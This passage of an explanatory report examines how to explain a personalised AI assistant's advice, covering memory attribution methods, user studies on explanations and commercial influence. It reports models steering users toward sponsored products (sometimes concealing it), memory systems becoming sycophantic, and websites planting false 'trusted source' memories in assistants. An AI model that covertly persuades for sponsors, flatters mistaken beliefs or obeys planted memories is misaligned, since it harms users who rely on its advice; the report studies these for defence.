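Another difficulty is that a loan model normally gives the same output every time it receives the same data, whereas an assistant may tell Ana to wait on one run and to apply on the next. *ConMem* (2026), which compares answers with and without a memory, warns that answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the memory. The effect of a memory is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

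effect of *m* = P(*r* given *q* and *C*) − P(*r* given *q* and *C* without *m*)

Here *m* is the memory, *r* is the recommendation, *q* is Ana's question and *C* is all the context the assistant had when it answered.

Suppose the company runs Ana's request 20 times with everything included and 20 times without the travel note. The assistant recommends waiting in 17 of the first 20 runs and 6 of the second 20. Including the note therefore raises the estimated probability that the assistant recommends waiting by 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55.

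With so few runs, chance could have shifted either figure. The standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20), or about 0.13. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the difference gives a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.80. The note very probably made a difference, but the company can't tell whether the effect was moderate or very large. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side of the estimate would take about 130 runs of each kind.

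The company also has to decide what to hold fixed. The travel note may have led the assistant to search for burnout and find the article. If the company removes the note but leaves the article in the input, it measures only the note's direct effect. If the assistant searches again without the note, the test includes the indirect effect too, but the new search may return different pages for unrelated reasons. Ana probably cares about the total effect, since she wants to know what the assistant would have advised if the company had never stored the note.

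### When two notes say the same thing

Suppose Ana's assistant has also saved "prefers to avoid business trips". Either note alone is enough to make the assistant cautious, and having both doesn't make it more cautious.

| Notes in the input | Probability of "wait" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Only the first | 0.85 |
| Only the second | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Removing either note alone leaves the probability at 0.85. Testing one note at a time would therefore show an effect of zero for each, although together they raise the probability by 0.55.

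*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoid this problem by dividing the total effect among the notes. The calculation adds the notes to an empty context one at a time and records how much each one changes the probability. A note's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If Ana's first note is added first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.85, a change of 0.55. If it is added second, the probability doesn't change. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.275, and so is the other note's. The two values add up to the total effect of 0.55.

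With more notes, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

where φᵢ is the value of note *i*, *n* is the number of notes and *S* is any group of notes that doesn't include *i*. The number of notes in that group is |S|, *v* is the probability of the recommendation with a given group, and Σ means adding up the results for all such groups. The fraction is the chance that exactly the notes in *S* come before note *i* in a random order.

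*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches by planting false memories in long conversations. In one case, John had been in Italy in December 2023, but two differently worded memories put him there in January. In the 285 cases with such duplicates, removing one memory at a time identified 12.3% of the false memories, compared with 83.2% for a method based on Shapley values. When there was only one false memory, removal identified it in 68.3% of cases.

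Shapley values also don't show Ana which notes she has to delete to lower the probability. Suppose instead that the assistant becomes cautious only if it has both notes, so that the probability is 0.85 with both and 0.30 otherwise. Each note's Shapley value is again 0.275. But deleting either note would now lower the probability to 0.30, whereas deleting one of the duplicates would change nothing.

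To deal with this, Yang and colleagues finish by ranking the memories by how much harm they seem to do. They remove the worst one, then the worst two, and so on, checking the answer each time, and keep the smallest of these sets that gives the best verified improvement. The result is close to a counterfactual explanation in Wachter's sense, with distance measured by the number of memories removed. Ana's version could read, "Without these two notes, the assistant would probably have told you to apply now." However, the method picked out exactly the false memories in only 47.0% of all cases, so it often removed harmless memories or missed false ones. The researchers also had right answers to check against, whereas Ana's company could check only whether the advice changed.

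### Getting by with fewer runs

Exact Shapley values require the probability for every combination of notes. Five notes have 32 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Yang and colleagues therefore average over 16 random orders. Even removing one item at a time takes one run for each item plus one with everything included. *AttriBoT* (2024) points out that, with a long context, this can take far more computation than producing the answer did.

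Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper method:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Leave out a random selection of the parts and record how likely the model is to write the same statement as before.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear model, which predicts the result by adding up a weight for each part that was left in.

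The weights are the scores. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of them to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas removing them one at a time would have taken 99 runs. In tests with two small models and three kinds of task, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including one-at-a-time removal. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

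ContextCite avoids some of the sampling noise in Ana's 40 runs because it reads the probability of a statement directly from the model instead of generating new replies and counting them. The company can read these probabilities, but Ana can't. The scores also depend on the exact wording of the original reply. If that reply said "wait a year" and the model is now more likely to produce "hold off until next spring", its advice would seem to have changed.

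A linear model assumes that effects add up, which they don't for Ana's duplicate notes. Fitting one to the four probabilities in the table gives each note a weight of 0.275. That weight implies that removing one note would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.71, but it falls only to 0.85. ContextCite rescales the probabilities first, which changes the numbers, but the problem remains. In three examples that Yang and colleagues chose to illustrate duplicates, ContextCite identified one of the two false memories or neither.

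*MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values for web sources without rerunning the model on different combinations of them. It scores once how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculates the values from those scores. That may be a fair way to credit publishers, but it measures support, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure what caused the statement.

### How much memory changes answers

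Researchers have also compared answers with and without memory to measure how much difference memory makes in general. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used only memories that were accurate and relevant to the task. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without them to 77.3% with them. Of the answers that had been correct, 19.4% became wrong, and every one of these errors followed the memory. The test may have been small, since the percentages would fit 75 questions with 14 changed answers.

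In one example, an assistant that knows its user is a cardiologist can reasonably use technical language. But if the user prefers treatment A and the patient's results favour treatment B, the user's profession is no reason to recommend A. Removing the memory and comparing the two answers would show that it had changed the recommendation, but someone would still have to judge whether it should have. *ConMem* separates these questions by having one judge compare the quality of the answers without knowing which used the memory, and another check whether the memory affected the answer.

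Memory can also have too little effect. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences, including medical needs. They asked each system whether it remembered a preference, then gave it a task where that preference should matter. A second model judged whether the answer took the preference into account better than the same system's answer without memory. In one example, the assistant had stored a peanut allergy and still recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts. The best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, and rates were lowest for preferences related to health and therapy. So a company can't show that a note affected the advice by asking the assistant whether it remembers the note.

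The comparison without memory is necessary because an assistant can seem to use facts it never had. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) reports that assistants given facts about the user appeared to use them in 40.1 to 80.6% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. Assistants without the facts still appeared to use them in 11.0 to 27.5%. The Flash model had the highest rate with the facts, but Haiku's rate rose more, from 17.6% without them to 74.9% with them. An assistant that knows nothing about Ana might likewise advise caution simply because many people find promotions stressful.

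A saved memory can be tested against the original conversation as well as against no memory at all. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with models that read the earlier conversations directly. The memory systems were more *sycophantic*, meaning here that they more often went along with a user's mistaken belief. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. The company could therefore also replace "travel stresses her" with what Ana originally wrote and see whether the advice changes. If it does, the note's wording made the difference, and she would do better to correct the note than to delete it.

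### Scores for stored memories

In *MemLens*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a study assistant that gives each memory an approximate Shapley value and shows the values to users as coloured highlights. To reduce computation, it tests only a sample of the combinations of memories and uses a small model in place of the main one, but a memory that helps the small model may be useless to the larger one. The values measure how much a memory improves answers, so they wouldn't show Ana which way a note had pushed the advice.

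A company can't calculate such scores from its existing logs alone if its system always retrieves the same number of memories, as Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. Suppose the system always retrieves two, and 80% of its answers are good. The memories might add nothing, because the model would do just as well without them, or each might add 40 percentage points, because the model would always fail without them. Both explanations fit the log equally well, however many answers it contains. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory tests and didn't find one in which the log determined the value of any memory.

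The remedy is to vary how many memories the system retrieves and to include relevant ones that it has rarely retrieved. In one collection, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points in that collection and rose by 2.7 points in another. Behnam reports a confidence interval for each value that can be determined from the log and labels the others "undetermined". Ana's explanation could use the same label when nobody has tested a note. However, these values are averages over many questions, so even a precise one wouldn't show how the travel note affected her advice about the promotion.

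### Answering again without a note

A company could let Ana run the test herself by putting an "answer again without this" button beside each item. Google already has a coarser version. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that draws on a person's connected Google apps and lets them regenerate a response without personalisation. MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) reports that the feature reached free users in the United States in March.

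Google's help page calls the option "Try without personalization". Turning personalisation off for a chat excludes past chats, the user's standing instructions and connected apps together. If the advice changed, Ana would know that something personal might have mattered, but not what. She would avoid the problem with duplicates, because both notes would be excluded. When someone turns personalisation off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier part of it, so a remark about travel from ten minutes before could still affect the advice. People can regenerate only the latest response, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*.

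ChatGPT's Sources panel names individual items, but OpenAI lists no control there for rerunning an answer without one of them. Ana could delete the travel note and ask again, but she would lose the note and might still get an answer shaped by her old chats. A one-time rerun without the note would let her test the note's effect before deciding whether to delete it.

The rerun should start from the original question, without the assistant's first reply in the input. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat is no substitute, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that this often made the assistant repeat an answer that memory had shaped.

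One rerun would be weak evidence. At the rates in Ana's first test, the assistant would recommend applying in 70% of runs without the note. But if the note had no effect and the assistant recommended waiting in 85% of runs either way, she would still see the advice change 15% of the time. With five reruns, the assistant would recommend applying in a majority of them about 84% of the time if the note had the effect seen in the first test, and less than 3% of the time if it had none. The result could appear as "Without this note, the assistant suggested applying now in four of five tries." The result would be less clear for a closer decision, where the advice often changes by chance.

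Generating five extra answers would take too much computing for every restaurant suggestion, but probably not when someone has chosen to question advice about a promotion. Testing every item would take more computing and produce false alarms. If the company tested 40 notes that had no effect, each at the 95% level, about two would seem to matter by chance. It could instead start with a few reruns without any personal context. If the advice stayed the same, it could usually stop there. Otherwise, it could test the notes most likely to have affected the advice, treating those with similar meanings as one.

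## Whether explanations help people judge advice

A rerun can show Ana that the travel note changed the advice, but she still has to decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation helps her decide only if people who see it judge advice better than people who don't. Researchers have mostly tested this with quiz questions, exam problems and puzzles, because they need to know which answers are right.

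### Feeling informed, trusting and judging correctly

An explanation might make people feel that they understand the advice, or trust the assistant more, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers can ask people to rate their trust and how well they feel they understand. To measure judgement, researchers have to include some wrong advice and see whether people accept it.

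Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. Some answers came alone, others with a supporting paragraph, links to sources or both. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The paragraph raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so participants found wrong answers with a paragraph about as well justified as right ones.

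*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers measure how far people fall short of it in two ways that are easy to confuse:

- Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Since there were as many right answers as wrong ones, false trust was 78.2 ÷ (67.2 + 78.2), or 53.8%. With the paragraph, participants accepted 78.2% of the right answers and 82.8% of the wrong ones. False trust fell to 51.4% because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones.

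False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has false trust of 50% if half the answers are wrong, but only 5% if one in 20 is wrong.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Before chat assistants were common, many studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. An explanation could therefore improve people's scores just by making them defer to the AI more often.

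They ran their own experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that deferring to it would not be enough to improve accuracy. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the review or a short argument for the answer.

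Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception: explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less. One participant stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong. Ana won't learn whether she was right for at least a year, if ever.

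### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues tested kinds of explanation that language models now produce. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave each of them eight maths, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted problems that participants could follow but not solve. DeepSeek-R1 had got four of the eight right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

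The study had five groups of 25 participants. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument by a different model that the answer was correct. The fifth read arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
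|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that they increased false trust compared with giving no explanation. But the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That can't explain the difference, because they assigned people to groups at random and the other groups knew just as little.

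Acceptance of wrong answers doesn't support the conclusion about traces either. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted right answers nearly 15 percentage points more often. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw it accepted both right and wrong answers more often, but the increase for wrong answers was under four points.

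The study was too small to show that traces are harmless. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. A rough 95% interval for the trace's effect on wrong answers, calculated from these numbers, runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points.

The significance tests don't settle the matter, because they compare each group only with the group that saw both sides. Two differences were significant:

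- People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than those who saw both sides (*p* = 0.032).
- People who saw only the argument for the answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (*p* = 0.017).

The tests found no significant difference between traces and two-sided arguments in accuracy or in acceptance of wrong answers. No test compared traces with the answer alone. The researchers made 12 comparisons of people's judgements, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Two-sided arguments are therefore promising, but this study doesn't establish that they work better than traces.

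The group that saw both sides accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as the group that saw only the answer, but more of the answers it accepted were right. So seeing both sides doesn't seem to help just by making people more suspicious. In the example the paper prints, R1's answer is correct, and the case against it mainly lists mistakes someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. Some participants may have taken such weak objections as evidence that the answer was right.

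Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar idea by explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. This made no significant difference to accuracy, and participants found these explanations less useful.

Objections may also unsettle people who already know the answer. When participants in the exam study said they knew it, they correctly judged 80.0% of R1's answers with the answer alone, but only 61.5% with arguments on both sides. When they couldn't solve the problem, they correctly judged 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups were small, so the differences may be due to chance.

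The exam study also shows that people can believe an explanation has helped them understand an AI's reasoning when it contains no information about that reasoning. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument had the highest share of yes responses, at 83.0%, and the trace had the lowest, at 56.5%. But the model that wrote the one-sided argument had received only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer.

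People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). A company that chose explanations by asking users which ones helped could easily choose those that help them least in judging answers.

### The errors people miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an AI's reasoning, whereas participants in the exam study judged only the answer. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasons for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error,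 then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But unlike a contradiction, an omission gives readers nothing to point to. This matters for Ana because models often leave out what changed their answers, and her explanation might read well without mentioning the travel note.

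Asking a second model to check the reasoning only partly solves the problem. In tests, six models found 30 to 68% of the omissions, but 70 to 94% of the contradictions. Telling the checker to look specifically for omissions raised their detection to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that the models produced themselves.

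Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost as high as for sound reasoning, while those who found one rated it at 1.99. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that people stop looking for flaws once they like the verdict. The effect could run the other way, since finding an error might put someone off the verdict. If Ana already dreads the new job, she may well be less critical of advice to wait than a friend who wants her to apply, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

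The wording of the reasons also affected how often participants reported errors, from 50.4% of the time when it was cautious ("might", "perhaps") to 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Their agreement and trust hardly changed. A company that monitored only users' trust in its assistant would therefore not notice that a more confident tone was making them less critical.

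### Links and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues added links to some of Theta's answers, and these helped people judge the answers more than the supporting paragraph did. With links and no paragraph, people accepted more of the right answers (73.4%, up from 67.2%) and fewer of the wrong ones (68.2%, down from 78.2%). With both links and the paragraph, they accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, so most of the improvement on wrong answers was lost.

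The links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful people probably click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were generally relevant and accurate. The links that assistants normally give are less reliable, so they may help less.

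Three of the 12 paragraphs supporting a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory paragraphs and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the paragraphs for right answers contradicted itself, so it is unclear whether a contradiction would also make people reject good advice.

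Asking the assistant follow-up questions may not help much. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people answered questions using ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. If Ana questions the assistant further about the promotion, she may end up more certain without learning whether the advice is sound.

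### The cost of checking

People might accept wrong answers from AI because checking them is too much trouble. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they stand to gain. In their view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

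One study tested whether explanations help people judge advice, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares along each side), where finding the way out alone was hard but following a line was still fairly easy. In later experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted route, for example, takes less effort than a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which the reader has to trace on the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions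 when they could earn more for a correct answer.

A simplified version of this account, with one term added, is that checking is worthwhile if

c < p × d × L

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* is what the person would lose by following wrong advice. The added term is *d*, since a cheap check is no use if it can't find the mistake.

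This accounts for many of the results above. A highlighted route through a large maze makes *c* low and *d* high, and so does a paragraph with two population figures that contradict its conclusion. Reading a beer review took about 17 seconds, so highlighting part of it could save very little effort. A solution to a hard physics problem takes a lot of work to check, so *c* stays high. When a step is missing, *d* is low however carefully someone reads.

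The effort of checking doesn't explain all of these results. If people were only avoiding that effort, adding a supporting paragraph they didn't check should not have changed how often they accepted wrong answers, but they accepted more. People also missed more errors when the wording was confident, although the reasoning was no harder to check. Explanations therefore seem to persuade people as well as help them check. Whether an explanation helps people judge advice probably depends on which effect is stronger, and on whether they can find the error at all.

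Ana can most easily check what the explanation says about her. She can read "an eight-month-old note that travel stresses you" and know within seconds whether it is still true, while finding out whether a management course would improve her chances could take days. If explanations help people judge advice by making it easier to check, one that puts the note first should help her more than a well-written paragraph about the value of preparation.

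### From exam problems to a promotion

These five studies tested reasons, sources, counterarguments and the wording of reasons. None told people which personal information the advice was based on, what would have changed the advice, or who had paid for it, so it is still unknown whether these details help people judge advice. The experiments also differ from Ana's situation in other ways.

No one could calculate Ana's false trust because, unlike the exam problems, her question of whether to wait a year has no answer that anyone can know for certain. Even if she waits and is happy, she won't know what would have happened if she had applied. The moral situations are closer to her case because people can reasonably disagree about them, but Park and colleagues measured what participants said about the system, not whether they would act on its verdict.

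Ana also knows things about her life that the assistant doesn't, so she can compare its advice with her experience of work and travel. Participants in the exam study could rarely check the answers against their own knowledge. Explanations should therefore be more useful to her than to them, at least when they make specific claims about her. For claims about burnout in general, she is in much the same position as the participants.

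In two of the studies, half of the answers were wrong, which is probably far more than a good assistant gets wrong in everyday use. If only 10% had been wrong in the exam study, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed there, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace. But acceptance rates would probably change, because people who seldom see a mistake have less reason to look for one. An assistant that is usually right could therefore leave Ana less prepared for when it is wrong.

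Higher stakes may make people more careful. The maze participants checked more carefully for slightly more money, and a promotion is worth much more. But the experiments lasted a single session with an unfamiliar system, so they don't show whether people stay careful after months of good suggestions about trains and restaurants. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that mazes sacrifice some realism, but they chose mazes because they could control how hard the task was and how easy the explanation was to check.

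An experiment could come closer to Ana's case without anyone having to decide what is best for her. Participants would consent to some unspecified changes to a test account. Researchers would then plant a false memory in the account and have the assistant give advice that depends on it. Some participants would see only the advice, some would see general reasons, and some would see the memory itself. The researchers could count how many people in each group noticed the false memory and how many followed the advice anyway. They would need to repeat the test with true memories to find out whether the explanation merely made people suspicious.

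## Aims, payment and nudges in decisions and routines

Even if the travel note is true and the article on burnout is sound, the advice may serve someone other than Ana. A training provider may have paid the company to mention its course, or the company may earn more when she keeps chatting. She can't detect either from the reasons given for the advice.

### What reasons leave out

The assistant's reasons describe the option it recommended. "It covers budgeting and takes six weeks" may be true of 20 courses, so it doesn't explain why Ana's assistant picked this one. Four things could explain the choice, but most of the evidence for them isn't in the reasons the assistant gives.

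| What Ana can't infer | Who decides it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer trained the model to do, such as write replies that users rate highly | The model's developer | Training documents, since the run record covers only one response |
| Standing instructions, such as "favour our partners' courses" | The *operator*, meaning the company that runs the product | The run record |
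| Payment | The operator and its advertisers | Contracts and the logs of the advertising system |
| Options she never saw | The search software, the operator's filters and the model | Partly the run record, which lists what the software retrieved but not what a filter had already removed |

If a company discloses its business model only when Ana signs up, she is unlikely to remember it when she asks about the promotion. Consumer Reports requires companies with AI financial products to disclose their revenue sources before or at account creation, but doesn't accept this as a substitute for disclosure beside each recommendation.

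### Advertising in ChatGPT and elsewhere

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see them.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company separates ads from answers. Ads appear below the reply with a label. A separate system selects them, the chat model doesn't have access to them by default, and advertisers can't alter the reply. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about sensitive topics such as mental health. Users can open "About this ad" to see why they were shown it.

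In February, OpenAI wrote that the most relevant ad would appear first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. If personalised ads are on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the model's own replies to choose ads. Advice to take a management course could therefore bring up an ad for one directly underneath. The advertiser would not have influenced the advice, but Ana might easily mistake the ad for the next step.

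OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. Users can't confirm either claim from what they see. An auditor could partly test the first, because people on the free plan can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features. The auditor would ask the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads, and compare the answers. This would miss any commercial influence on both kinds of account, such as a bias from training.

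*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed other companies' own documentation. Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and Microsoft puts them in Copilot's search and answers. Anthropic states that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses. The survey found that most companies use clearly labelled ad units. It found no publicly documented product with an open auction for sponsored content inside the generated text, although a company could have a private arrangement.

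### Instructions to favour a product

An operator can also promote a product by telling the model to recommend it. The payment then affects the answer itself, and there is no separate ad box to label. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle these conflicts between the user's interests and the company's. Most of the 23 models it tested recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That paper also closely reproduced the study's main estimate on other models.

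*Just Ask for a Table* also tested four short requests that a user could add to the question. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten openly available models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table presumably helps because it puts the cheaper flight next to the sponsored one. It can't help if the operator's software never retrieved the cheaper flight.

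Ordinary quality tests might not reveal such instructions. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling models to advertise while answering lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether sponsored advice changes what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

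| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

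Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most participants noticed none. When the assistant was persuading openly, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

The models wrote about 67 more words on sponsored books than on others. They also described the other books flatly and with caveats. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than anything the models did to praise the sponsored books. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove the tactics caused the choices. If this happened to Ana, each sentence about the sponsored course could be accurate, and the bias would be in the single dull line about a free one.

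The warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. They may help somewhat, but even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers collected the labelled group's data a few weeks after the unlabelled group's, so the two samples may have differed slightly.

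Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label marked the product but didn't help people recognise the assistant's arguments as persuasion. If so, a fuller disclosure would include the instruction and the alternatives: "The company told the assistant to favour this provider. It also found four other courses, two of them free." Their experiment didn't test such wording. *LLMAdBench* (2026) could help separate the effects of labels from those of position, since it places the same ad at four points in an answer, with and without a label.

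These results apply to assistants that operators have told to persuade. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the neutral placement in the second row, which did not have a significantly greater effect than the search page. The books were cheap, and people might take more care over a course that costs £2,000. But a real advertiser would target the most likely buyers instead of promoting books at random.

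### Preferences planted by websites

A third party can try to influence advice without paying the assistant's operator. Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies use AI summary buttons on their websites to try to make the user's assistant remember them as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 such attempts by 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

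Microsoft counted attempts and did not count how many assistants gave biased advice because of them. It found that success varied between products and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour could no longer be reproduced. The 50 examples came from links in email traffic, so they don't show how many users have assistants with such an entry stored in memory.

A planted entry is particularly hard to recognise because it looks like the user's own preference. If "trusts Brightway for career training" (an invented company) appeared among Ana's memories, the assistant could truthfully explain that it had used a saved preference. To recognise the entry as planted, Ana would need to see where it came from, such as "saved when you opened a link on Brightway's website".

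Microsoft advises people to review the memories their AI assistant has saved and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is less dependable because the explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

### Suggestions that come before a question

So far Ana has asked for advice and received it, but an assistant that manages her routine also acts without being asked. It might remind her to rest on Tuesday evenings, leave a job notice out of her morning summary, or set "decline" as the *default* reply to an invitation, the option that takes effect unless she changes it. These are *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely to be chosen without ruling out the others.

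An explanation under an answer doesn't cover nudges well. There may be no answer to explain, and Ana can't ask why the summary left out a notice if she doesn't know the notice existed. A useful display would show what triggered the suggestion, who set it up and what the software left out, and would let her turn the suggestion off. One reminder hardly matters, so she would also need a monthly view of how often she accepted the defaults.

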